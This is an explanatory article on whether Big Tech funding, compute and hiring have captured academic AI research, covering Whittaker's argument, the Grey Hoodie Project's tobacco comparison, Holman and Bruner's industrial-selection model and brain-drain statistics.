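# Big Tech funding of academic AI research and the charge of capture

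## What does it mean to say that Big Tech has captured academic AI research?

"Big Tech" refers to the few very large technology companies that build or sell AI, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, though the exact list varies by study. These companies pay for much of the university research on AI, hire many of the researchers, and own most of the compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. Legislators, courts and reporters turn to university researchers for independent opinions of the companies' products, including how dangerous they are. Since about 2021, several critics have argued that the companies have captured academic AI research and that these opinions deserve less trust than they get.

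A company can support academics by giving a professor a research grant, paying a doctoral student's fellowship, hiring an academic as a consultant, or sharing one with a university through a joint post. It may also sponsor the conferences where the field publishes, provide free computing time, or supply user data that no grant could buy. Gifts from people who made their fortunes in the industry are harder to classify. The ethicist Wendell Wallach objected in Fortune (2022) to a gift that set up a programme on AI and national power at Yale under the name of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. An industry tie is any funding, employment or collaboration that links an academic to a company. Studies differ in which of these they count, so their percentages are hard to compare.

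A conflict of interest is a financial or personal stake that could bias a researcher's judgement, whether or not it does. Journals ask authors to declare such conflicts, but in research on technology the declarations seem incomplete. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) counted more than a thousand recipients of Meta funding or fellowships on the company's research blog. In OpenAlex, a database of publications, they found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta or Facebook as a funder. This suggests under-reporting but doesn't measure it, because one figure counts people and the other counts papers. The researchers also found papers whose authors disclosed company funding but declared no competing interests.

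An institution as a whole is captured when it is meant to judge an industry independently but comes to serve that industry's interests, whether or not anyone intends it. A field full of conflicts of interest may still judge well if rivals check each other's work. Less obviously, a field may gradually become captured even if every member would pass an ethics review.

### Three versions of the charge

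Critics mean different things by "capture." *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, argues that companies fund academics, much as tobacco firms once did, and that this funding buys influence over what academics study and say. If capture works this way, it matters a great deal which academics took grants.

Meredith Whittaker, who once led a research group at Google and now heads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that academics who have never taken a company's money may still need its machines and data, and that a company that can withhold these has power over the research. *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers* (2024) makes the argument more harshly, saying that companies ration their resources as "a means of scientific coercion". The complaint has since spread to mathematics. *It is time for a New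 Deal for mathematics* (2026) objects that OpenAI announced three results in October 2026 without disclosing its methods, prompts or data, after first passing the results to individual scientists, one of whom it did not name. The essay calls this an "opaque patronage system".

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023) focus on where AI research happens. Professors and new PhDs have left universities for companies, in what is usually called the brain drain, and the leading research has gone with them. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* describes the fear that only a handful of firms will be able to do cutting-edge research. The move may also change which questions researchers ask. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), corporate AI research focuses more on work done before a product's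 release, such as alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend) and testing, than on problems that appear in use, such as bias.

Each of these charges, which concern funding, computing power and hiring, can be true without the others. A university that refused every company grant would still rent company servers, and one with its own supercomputer could still lose its best people to better salaries. "Capture" describes the brain drain only loosely, because a field that has lost its strongest members is weaker but not necessarily under anyone's control.

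### Whittaker's argument, step by step

Whittaker begins by arguing that the AI "advances" of the 2010s came mainly from data and compute concentrated in a few corporations, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, a trade-press summary of her essay, gives her starting point as AlexNet, the image-recognition program whose success in 2012 set off the boom in neural networks.

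She infers from this that universities depend on a few firms. If progress requires resources that those firms own, universities that want to take part must go to them, and the firms gain influence over the direction of AI and the institutions that study it. Her examples include company-sponsored PhDs, company offices on campus, and a partnership between Amazon and the National Science Foundation, a US government funder of basic research, to define "fairness". She also criticises Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models for giving large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) a grander new name while they were under attack. She distrusts official calls to "democratize" access to AI because the US commission that issued them was "populated by tech executives". Shah (2025), in *The steep cost of capture*, reads her as saying that most of the public money would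 end up back with the same companies.

Whittaker draws her evidence for the effects of dependence from the Cold War, when the US military dominated scientific research and, she argues, used its position "to punish whistleblowers, chill dissent, and incentivize complacency". She sees the technology industry, now under pressure from regulators, promoting friendly accounts of itself and sidelining critics in much the same way. That leaves critical researchers inside and outside universities in what she calls a "treacherous position", and the public without knowledge of AI's harms when it most needs it. According to Shah's summary, she proposes that academics and technology workers name the bias openly and organise to protect one another from reprisals.

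Whittaker's opening premise is the least secure part of her argument. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a university team in Toronto trained AlexNet on ImageNet, a picture collection that academics had assembled, and the corporate contribution was Nvidia's graphics chips and the CUDA software that opened them to other uses. A computer-vision researcher who had doubted neural networks, writing in Communications of the ACM, credits technical innovations as well as "big data" and "big computation". Whittaker has a point about scale, since the AlexNet team expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm* (2025), by Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, quotes that line with approval for its candour. But the paper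 also notes that graduate students could assemble the hardware themselves in 2012, so scale already mattered before it was concentrated in anyone's hands.

The transformer is a harder case for Whittaker's argument because this basic advance came from a company laboratory. Google researchers published the neural network design in 2017, and it became the basis of modern language models. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) puts the cost of building the first transformer model at under $1,000. That figure almost certainly excludes salaries, but it is too low for a large stock of computing power to explain the advance. The same brief puts the cost of Google's Gemini Ultra, in 2023, at almost $200 million, some 200,000 times as much. So even if Whittaker is wrong about where the ideas came from, she could still be right about dependence, because a university that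 wants to build a leading model has to pay today's price.

Shah raises two further objections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral built leading models without being long-established giants, so he sees the boom more as a race to commercialise an expensive technology than as a trick by monopolists. He also thinks that learning how far old methods go with more compute was a discovery in its own right. But he concedes that newcomers do nothing to reduce researchers' dependence on the industry's goodwill. That concession matters more to the question of capture than his objection about newcomers, because it makes little difference to an academic whether the firm that grants access is old or new.

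The Cold War parallel is mixed evidence. Military money dominated the field's early years. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) cites an estimate that 75% of US funding for AI research between 1964 and 1974 came from military sources, but adds that the sponsors often let researchers set their own direction. One possible example of punishment among Whittaker's references is the case of Aldric Saucier, a critic of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme nicknamed "Star Wars". Lardner (1992), in *Star Wars whistle blower loses his security clearance*, reported that the Army withdrew his clearance and accused him of lying about his academic credentials. The Army had already given him notice of dismissal for "unacceptable performance". According to Deseret News, Pentagon reviewers had harshly criticised one of his papers, while scientists consulted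 by the Federation of American Scientists found merit in it. Whether or not the accusations were true, Saucier was an Army employee, so his case is weak evidence about the treatment of professors.

In May 1985, more than 700 scientists, including 54 Nobel laureates, called for an end to Star Wars research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'* (1985). By 1986, some 3,850 faculty members and senior researchers had signed a pledge to take no part in it. Others took the money and carried on as before. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* reported that a Cornell engineer used it to grow semiconductor crystals. The funding does not appear to have silenced the profession. But a physicist who refused Star Wars money could go on doing physics, whereas an AI researcher who refuses the companies' resources may have to change subject,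 if Whittaker is right about dependence. Her parallel would then understate the problem.

*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) traces how the US Department of Defense, an older patron than Big Tech, still funds academic AI research. It describes the relation as mutual "enlistment", in which military priorities shape the research and the laboratories' promises shape those priorities. Research can therefore be independent of Big Tech and still be shaped by the military.

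### How a field can lean when nobody is bought

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how an industry can distort the evidence about its products without committing fraud. Companies start out knowing more than outside researchers do. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents that, they said, showed the company had hidden research on risks to children in virtual reality and its lawyers had advised researchers against collecting sensitive data. Meta responded that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy. If a company withholds such research, even honest academics outside it have to work from incomplete evidence.

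The research a company does publish can mislead because the company chooses which results to release. Meta's researchers have reported that Facebook helps people through grief and increases voter turnout, and both findings may be true. Facebook employees also reported a large fall in hate speech after the platform banned several key accounts, but the company had acted during a spike in hate speech that might have subsided anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed.

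The choice of statistical standard also affects which results count as significant. In one study of benefits to well-being, Meta accepted results at a significance threshold of 0.1, which is a lenient standard for ruling out chance. The collaborations on possible harms to the 2020 US election used stricter corrections for the number of hypotheses tested. Leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after, and the researchers reported no significant effect, though even the corrected value would have passed the 0.1 threshold. Correction is good practice, so any fault would lie in applying a more lenient standard to benefits than to harms.

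Funding can also draw attention away from a company's product, even if the research is sound. Coca-Cola paid for research on sedentary living as a cause of obesity, and Facebook produced a study that attributed political polarisation more to users than to the company's algorithm.

Companies also control researchers' access to data. Platforms that once gave academics broad access have cut most of it off, and X told some researchers to delete the data they held or pay $42,000 a month. The remaining access comes with conditions. Meta had to approve every experimental design in the 2020 election studies, and the project's independent observer called the result "independence by permission". During the study period, Meta also ran 63 undisclosed temporary measures against harmful content, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare to fitting filters on a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

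Nearly all these cases come from social media, and they apply to some questions about AI better than others. Outsiders can learn a good deal about what an AI system can do, because anyone can question a chatbot and researchers can download some models and examine how they work. It is harder for outsiders to study how months of use affect people, because the company holds the records of that use.

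### Industrial selection

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that selective funding can bias a field without corrupting any individual researcher. Their example comes from cardiology. Around 1980 many cardiologists believed that drugs which suppressed irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients lived, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quick method. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, whose views had not changed, kept his funding, published prolifically and became influential. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs raised the risk of death. By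 one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Many industry-funded researchers had helped to lead that trial, which is evidence against the idea that the companies had bought them.

Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection, the bias that arises when a company funds researchers whose honest methods already tend to give results it likes. Suppose 100 researchers study whether a product does harm, and each publishes one paper a year. Fifty use a method that finds harm 60% of the time, and fifty use one that finds it 20% of the time. The first group publishes 30 papers reporting harm and the second publishes 10, so 40% of all papers report harm. If a funder then doubles the second group's output, 50 of 150 papers report harm, and the share falls to 33% even though no researcher has changed their mind.

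The effect can continue after the funding ends. If students learn their method from whoever publishes most, two-thirds of the next generation will use the second method, and the share will stay at 33% even if the funder withdraws. If the funder keeps doubling the output of the group using the second method, the share will drop to 28%. These figures don't show which method is better. If the first method exaggerates harm, the funder has moved the field closer to the truth. A donor who favoured alarming results could also raise the share in the same way.

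Holman and Bruner's own model is a computer simulation of 20 researchers choosing between two treatments. Giving the drug succeeds 45% of the time and withholding it succeeds 50% of the time. Each researcher runs trials of whichever option currently looks better, then uses Bayes's rule to update on their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. Their methods differ, so the drug looks more effective in some researchers' trials than in others'. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the method of researcher *k* with probability *E*ₖ/Σ*E*, which is *k*'s number of trials per round divided by everyone's total. The company gives extra trials to any researcher whose method makes the drug look better than its true success rate by more than a set margin, but it doesn't change anyone's beliefs directly.

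Even modest company funding made the community markedly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. The effect vanished when all the researchers used the same method, because the company then had no differences in method to select among. But diversity of method also did harm without funding. Many unfunded runs ended in the wrong consensus, so a field without company money can still reach the wrong conclusion.

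In the model, a public agency that used its funding to reward the most productive researchers made the bias worse, because company support had helped those researchers become productive. The community did much better when the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging merit. It would be hard to persuade a funding panel to adopt that rule, since the panel would have to disregard good work because of who had paid for it.

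A simulation of this kind shows that selection can bias an honest field, but not how much it has biased AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry-funded papers are gaining in citation impact and increasingly cite one another. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies funding the busiest topics. A sponsorship effect is a measured tendency of industry-funded studies to reach conclusions that suit the funder more often than other studies do. Finding one would not settle the matter either, because persuasion and selection both produce it. Telling them apart requires looking at what the same researchers published before they were funded, as Holman and Bruner did when they compared Morganroth's methods in 1978 with his methods in 1986.

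## What did the Grey Hoodie Project find, and does the comparison with Big Tobacco hold?

The drug companies in Holman and Bruner's example could have skewed cardiology unintentionally, but the cigarette companies' own files prove that they meant to mislead. That is why people who suspect an industry of buying science usually compare it to tobacco. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) applies the comparison to Big Tech. The Abdallas, brothers who were then students at Toronto and Harvard, presented the paper at a conference on AI and ethics in 2021.

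### How the cigarette companies used research

In 1952 Reader's Digest, then a leading source of medical information for the American public, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton" on the link between smoking and lung cancer. Demand for cigarettes fell. The tobacco companies privately accepted the science, but in 1954 they ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. In it they told some 43 million readers that they put people's health above every other consideration in their business.

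The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton ran the campaign. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John W. Hill, convinced the companies' chief executives that they should support science rather than shun it, because research money could amplify the sceptics. The companies set up a research committee, advised by distinguished scientists, and later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research. In 1986 the council boasted that it had given independent researchers more than $130 million and that this funding had led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

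Abdalla and Abdalla accept that much of this research was good. But most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually decided what to fund, and they rejected any proposal that acknowledged smoking was dangerous or nicotine was addictive. They preferred projects that pointed to other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets.

In the 1980s, as attention turned to second-hand smoke, Philip Morris began Project Whitecoat, a covert search for European scientists who had no previous connection with tobacco and might testify against regulation. The Abdallas adapted the project's name for their paper's title because computer scientists are more likely to wear grey hoodies than white coats.

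Outsiders learnt the purpose of the funding from documents that emerged through whistleblowers and lawsuits. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first published research on the documents to 1995, four decades after the Frank Statement. A legal settlement dissolved the council in 1998, and in 2006 a court banned the American companies from re-creating it, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*

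### Four goals of industry funding

Abdalla and Abdalla take four goals from the literature on tobacco and ask whether Big Tech's funding could serve them too. One goal is to look socially responsible. At a cigarette liability trial in Mississippi in 1990, lawyers showed the jury a list of all the universities and medical schools that the tobacco industry's research council had supported. The technology example is the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to work out good practice. Access Now, a human rights group, resigned in 2020, saying that the partnership had not changed its member companies' attitudes. The partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied in a VentureBeat interview, reported in *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common*, that changing large companies takes time. The complaint about the partnership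 is that charities lent it their reputations and got little power in return, which is milder than the complaint about the council.

Companies may also want influence over universities and their events. When law students at the University of Toronto helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor, Imperial Tobacco retaliated by withholding its usual funding for the law faculty's annual conference. Abdalla and Abdalla report no such reprisal by a technology company and rely instead on evidence of sponsorship. NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, had at least two Big Tech sponsors at its highest tier every year from 2015. Of its workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019, all but one had an organiser with a current or recent Big Tech affiliation, and the exception featured the heads of AI at four large banks.

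A sponsor's power depends on whether the conference could manage without it. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, commenting on Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, wrote that the conferences he had worked on covered their core costs from registration fees and spent company money on things they could do without, such as student travel grants.

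Influence over research questions is easier to document, at least inside the companies. The tobacco council moved money from the effects of smoking to the basic science of cancer. Google introduced a review of its own scientists' papers on "sensitive topics" in 2020, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. Reuters reported that in at least three cases Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told the researchers behind one study, on systems that recommend content, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. Google declined to comment.

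That same month Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her after she resisted its efforts to suppress her research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say the research concerned problems with large language models. Both episodes show a company interfering with its own employees' research. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest that grants to academics may go through similar public relations checks, but they give no example. The interference does affect academics who co-write papers with company staff.

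The last goal is to find receptive academics, as Philip Morris did with Project Whitecoat. The best example from technology surfaced after the brothers had written their first version. *The paper has been very divisive* (Williams, 2021) describes a leaked document from October 2020 in which Google planned to use "academic allies" against European proposals to increase competition in digital advertising. The brothers' paper relies partly on the example of a professor at George Mason University who criticised antitrust scrutiny of Google in research that the company had indirectly funded. He then joined the Federal Trade Commission, which dropped its case. Mohamed Abdalla calls this example "quite weak" in Future of Life Institute's *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), because Google may have funded the professor for views he already held,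 which would be industrial selection.

### What the faculty study measured

The paper's most quoted numbers come from a survey of tenured and tenure-track research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Abdalla and Abdalla read the professors' web pages and CVs and looked for three kinds of tie to any of 14 companies: a grant or award to the professor, support during graduate or postdoctoral training, and past or present employment, including internships and consulting. They answered yes, no or unknown for each professor. They counted professors as "AI ethics" faculty if they had at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

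The published percentages exclude everyone marked unknown. The last column of this table includes them and gives a range, from counting them all as no to counting them all as yes. For company grants to all professors, the range is 77/267 to (77 + 118)/267.

| Group and type of tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All professors, grant or award | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
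| AI professors, grant or award | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| AI ethics faculty, grant or award | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| All professors, any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| AI ethics faculty, any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

The data cannot show whether most of the professors received grants or awards from Big Tech, because those who post full CVs may differ from those who don't. The 52% figure is too high if professors with company awards are more likely to list them. It could also be too low, since the brothers treated published CVs as complete and some professors may leave awards out. The figures for financial ties of any kind are more reliable. Even if every professor whose ties are unknown had none, 65% of the ethics faculty would have had some financial connection with Big Tech.

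The data contain no evidence that companies single out ethicists for grants, since the share is also 58% among AI professors generally. Abdalla and Abdalla included the AI professors because the companies' growing interest in AI of any kind might explain the result. The study also required only one paper in five years to count someone as working on ethics, so many of the 49 were probably technical researchers who had written about fairness once or twice.

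The paper says that 58% of ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", but the survey asked whether they had ever received any, so a small award from early in a career counts the same as a large current grant. The list of companies includes IBM, Intel and Samsung, whose grants to computer scientists may have had nothing to do with AI. The paper discloses that Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, so he would himself have counted as having some tie to the companies.

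In a smaller study of commentary in Nature and Science, the brothers searched for pieces published after 2015 that paired machine learning with words such as "fairness", "bias" or "ethics", and excluded those by the journals' own journalists. That left 51 articles, of which 17 dealt with the effects of AI on society. Ten of the 17 (59%) had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to Big Tech. A paper with many authors can easily meet that criterion, and 17 papers are too few for a precise percentage.

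Neither study looked at what the funded academics had concluded. The brothers could have made a start by comparing the writings of the 19 ethics professors who had company awards with those of the 14 who didn't. The broader measure would not have allowed a useful comparison, because only one professor fell outside it. They infer the effect on AI research from earlier findings in other fields that industry money biases results.

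Later writers have dropped some of these limits. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) credits Abdalla and Abdalla with showing that the large majority of computer science faculty have taken money from Big Tech or worked for it. Their study covered only four elite universities, and they warn against generalising from them. Princeton CITP's post says that 84% of computer science professors receive at least some industry funding. If that number comes from the Grey Hoodie paper, as seems likely, the post omits that it excludes professors whose funding is unknown, presents past ties as current, and counts old internships as funding.

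### Objections to the comparison

Academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial", according to Williams. Mohamed Abdalla told The Register, in *Big Tech bankrolling AI ethics research and events seems very familiar* (2021), that every reviewer at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, gave it the lowest possible scores. Two of the three reviewers at the conference that accepted it gave it the highest. The paper criticises FAccT for taking Big Tech's money every year, which may have irritated its reviewers, but they may also have found the argument weak.

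Abdalla and Abdalla say outright that they cannot prove Big Tech intends to influence academia, because litigation has not forced its files into the open, as it did with tobacco companies. They think that most academics are honest and that funding distorts research even when nobody plans it. The paper therefore doesn't allege a literal conspiracy, but its name and structure invite that reading. They named it after a covert operation and explain the name as a reference to "the buying out of technical academics". They also organise their evidence under four goals, which implies that somebody has those goals. Without intent, each "goal" becomes a possible effect of funding, and they would need to show that funding has that effect.

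The brothers say they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. Colleagues who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research until the comparison made them think about it. The comparison may be a good way to get readers' attention, but disgust at cigarette companies doesn't show whether Google's grants have changed any papers.

Some of those colleagues answered that peer review would protect the field. Abdalla and Abdalla reply that medicine and public health also had peer review and did not treat it as a solution. They are right, because reviewers judge the papers in front of them and never see the studies that nobody would pay for. Some academics also say that they know who pays them and can allow for it. The brothers again point to other fields, where research has found that people are poor at correcting for their own conflicts of interest.

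AI's benefits are a more serious problem for the comparison. The brothers concede that most people think Big Tech has done more good than harm, and that it is easier to point to a death from smoking than to show that an algorithm has damaged a democracy. Evidence eventually settled the dispute about cigarettes, so historians can say which scientists were wrong. Most disputes about the dangers of AI remain open, and a company-funded academic who calls a system safe may be right. Cutting AI companies off from research would also do more harm than cutting off tobacco companies, because AI companies know things that universities need to learn.

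The comparison is also weak on timing. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that both industries increased their academic funding when public opinion turned against them, which for Big Tech they place in the second half of the 2010s. But Google told The Register in 2021 that it had made more than 6,500 grants to academic and outside researchers over 15 years, so it was funding research about a decade before opinion turned. The timing fits the companies' programmes on "responsible" AI much better than their funding of computer science as a whole. Even with those programmes, the companies could have wanted to recruit students or solve real problems, and their funding would have looked the same to an observer.

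Technology companies may be better placed than cigarette companies were to detect harm and control who sees the evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that digital products routinely gather data on their users, so the companies are more likely than most to discover harm in their daily work. The companies also decide which outsiders may see the data. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked documents that revealed internal research on Instagram's harmful effects on teenagers' mental health. This resembles the way cigarette companies kept what they knew to themselves, but it doesn't show that Facebook paid academics to contradict its research.

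The tobacco comparison therefore works best as a guide to what investigators should look for, and critics still use it that way. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, liken the AI industry's academic schemes to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. Across 100 news articles, they counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms, most aimed at regulation and public debate. They say they were not trying to measure how far capture extends.

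Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft did not comment on the paper when The Register asked. Google defended its grants as "unrestricted" and said that outside researchers brought fresh perspective to shared problems. Some years earlier, however, Google had dismissed a report on its own academic funding because Oracle, a rival, financed the group that wrote it. The brothers observe that Google evidently sees a funder's interests as a reason for doubt when the funder is another company. Frank Pasquale, a law professor, saw some merit in the comparison and was struck by how both industries had used uncertainty to delay legislation. Mohamed Abdalla said that, apart from his supervisors, the only professor who had told the brothers directly that he agreed was Max Tegmark of MIT.

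### Remedies

Abdalla and Abdalla want every researcher to post complete funding information online, including past affiliations. This would have removed most of the unknowns from their own survey. They don't regard disclosure as a cure, because it reveals a conflict of interest without removing it. They also ask universities to publish their position on company money, and to consider whether that money should go to departments or national funding bodies instead of individual researchers.

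The brothers would require people who study the effects of Big Tech's products on society to be financially independent of the companies. They suggest moving AI ethics out of computer science departments, much as bioethics has separated from medicine, so that technical researchers could go on taking company grants. Dietterich sees no evidence that companies control the technical agenda, but he agrees that academics must act as a counterweight on social questions. He would still let them accept the money if the company had no say in the research and an advisory committee reviewed it. Even with independent funding, ethicists would need the companies to give them access to their systems. The brothers recognise this and hope that legislation will force the companies to grant it.

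Individual researchers can refuse corporate money. At NeurIPS in 2020 Rediet Abebe, who was about to join Berkeley's faculty, said she would take none from Google. She argued that one person might keep her work separate from its funding, but a whole community paid by the same source would drift towards that source's interests. Mohamed Abdalla doubts that refusals will solve the problem. He told the Future of Life Institute that scrupulous researchers who turn the money down will lose jobs and promotions to others, and that their views will die out.

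He proposed to Williams that a central body manage industry money for elite universities, so that no professor would depend on one company's favour. He was not optimistic, since many senior computer scientists have close links to the industry and would resist the idea. The body's design would also matter. The Council for Tobacco Research was also a central body that passed industry money to universities, and it had eminent scientists as advisers, but it served the cigarette companies because their lawyers chose the projects.

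## How far does academic AI research depend on industry for people, compute and money?

Even if a central body handled every company grant, universities would still lose researchers to industry and need its compute. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson measured this wider dependence in a 2023 Science paper. They compared companies and universities on the inputs to AI research, mainly skilled people and computing power, and on its outputs, which were papers, large models and record scores on benchmarks (the standard tests for comparing AI systems).

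Newer work updates three of their measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics, covers new PhDs and new models. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026), which tracks the careers of about 150,000 computer scientists, gives a figure for conference papers.

| Industry's share of | Ahmed and colleagues, earliest | Ahmed and colleagues, latest | Newer figure |
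|---|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs in North America | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) | 63% (2024) |
| AI conference papers, counting any with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) | over 45% |
| Leading models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) | 92% (2025) |

The last row mixes two measures. Ahmed and colleagues looked at the ten largest models, but Stanford HAI uses a list of "notable" models that the research group Epoch AI picks by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations. Of the 95 models on the list for 2025, companies built 87, companies and universities built five together, and academia built one alone.

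Ahmed and colleagues also found that companies' hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006, though the starting number must have been small. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 221 AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018, or about 15 a year.

Ahmed and colleagues compared computing power by counting parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. In 2021 industry's image-classification models had on average 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison for today's leading systems because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing parameter counts for several of them. But outsiders can still estimate the compute used in training, and Stanford HAI reports that it is still rising.

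Universities still write most AI papers. They produced 68% of publications worldwide in 2024, compared with about 11% from companies. The number of industry papers among the year's 100 most-cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, though the count presumably leaves out joint papers, since Google's researchers alone contributed to seven. Academics can publish without a company, but they need one, or an enormous grant, to build a leading model.

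### Comparing the money

The Science article's most striking comparison, between industry and US government spending on AI, is also its least reliable. Industry spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion, a ratio of more than 200 to one. But the industry figure is global and isn't limited to research, while the government figure covers only one country and leaves out the Pentagon, an important funder of academic AI since the 1960s. For the European Union, the article cites an estimate that 67% of AI investment was private and 33% was public.

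Alphabet's spending on its laboratory DeepMind is a fairer comparison, because DeepMind does research. Alphabet spent $1.5 billion on it in 2019, as much as the civilian US government spent on AI in 2021.

Newer totals have the same weakness as the $340 billion figure. According to Quartz, the 2026 AI Index puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion. This money is invested in companies, and much of it will pay for data centres, sales staff and products.

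### Who leaves, and what they do next

Most studies of the brain drain track researchers through their publications, so they miss anyone who stops publishing. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by matching publication records to US census data on jobs and earnings. It followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades and found that the share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

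The 68% figure doesn't show how much of the research industry does, because the study counts people as researchers from their first paper onwards, including graduates who published once and became engineers. Industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. The study also counts every employer outside higher education as industry, including hospitals. Miserocchi and colleagues looked at six large companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM). Between 2005 and 2020, the share of computer science PhDs working for one of them three years after graduation rose from 5% to 11%, while the share in academia fell from 61% to 47%. Most of those outside academia therefore worked for other employers.

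Higher pay in industry gives academics a reason to leave. The top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 a year in 2001 and $1.9 million in 2021, while the top 1% in academia went from $301,000 to $392,000, all in 2015 dollars. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers leaving each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and early 2020s, and was much higher among the young. After 2017, young researchers who left went increasingly to firms that had at least 1,000 employees and were at least 20 years old. Google turned 20 in 2018, so its entry into this category may account for part of the shift.

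Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after leaving for industry, researchers were publishing about 65% fewer papers and obtaining roughly six times as many patents, relative to people who had moved from one university to another. Miserocchi and colleagues found a 57% drop in publications after five years among recruits to the six companies, compared with researchers who took tenure-track posts. Their rough estimate is that the public record loses about 1,050 AI papers a year and nearly 2,000 in other areas of computer science. They warn that this could be too high or too low, because researchers may publish unusually fast when they are hoping for a job offer.

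The evidence is mixed on how moving to industry affects the quality of researchers' work. Using the publication database OpenAlex, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) found in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved. Miserocchi and colleagues found that recruits to the six companies produced more high-impact AI papers than before, but fewer high-impact papers in the rest of computer science. Both findings could be true if companies concentrate their researchers on a few popular topics.

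Companies seem to want the most promising young academics. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), an essay on Schneier on Security, cites an estimate that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers with average citations ten years into theirs. The estimate apparently comes from the Jurowetzki study.

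Miserocchi and colleagues tested whether companies use publications to pick recruits. ICLR, a leading AI conference, publishes rejected papers along with the referees' scores. The economists studied some 18,000 first-time submitters, comparing those whose papers were accepted with similar people whose papers had similar scores but were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about three percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. Among students and postdoctoral researchers, it raised the chance of joining one of the conference's sponsors by ten points within three years.

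Recruiting gives companies a plain commercial reason to sponsor conferences, which weakens the Grey Hoodie paper's use of sponsorship as evidence that they are seeking influence. But it also gives students a reason to write the kind of paper that companies like, years before any company has paid them.

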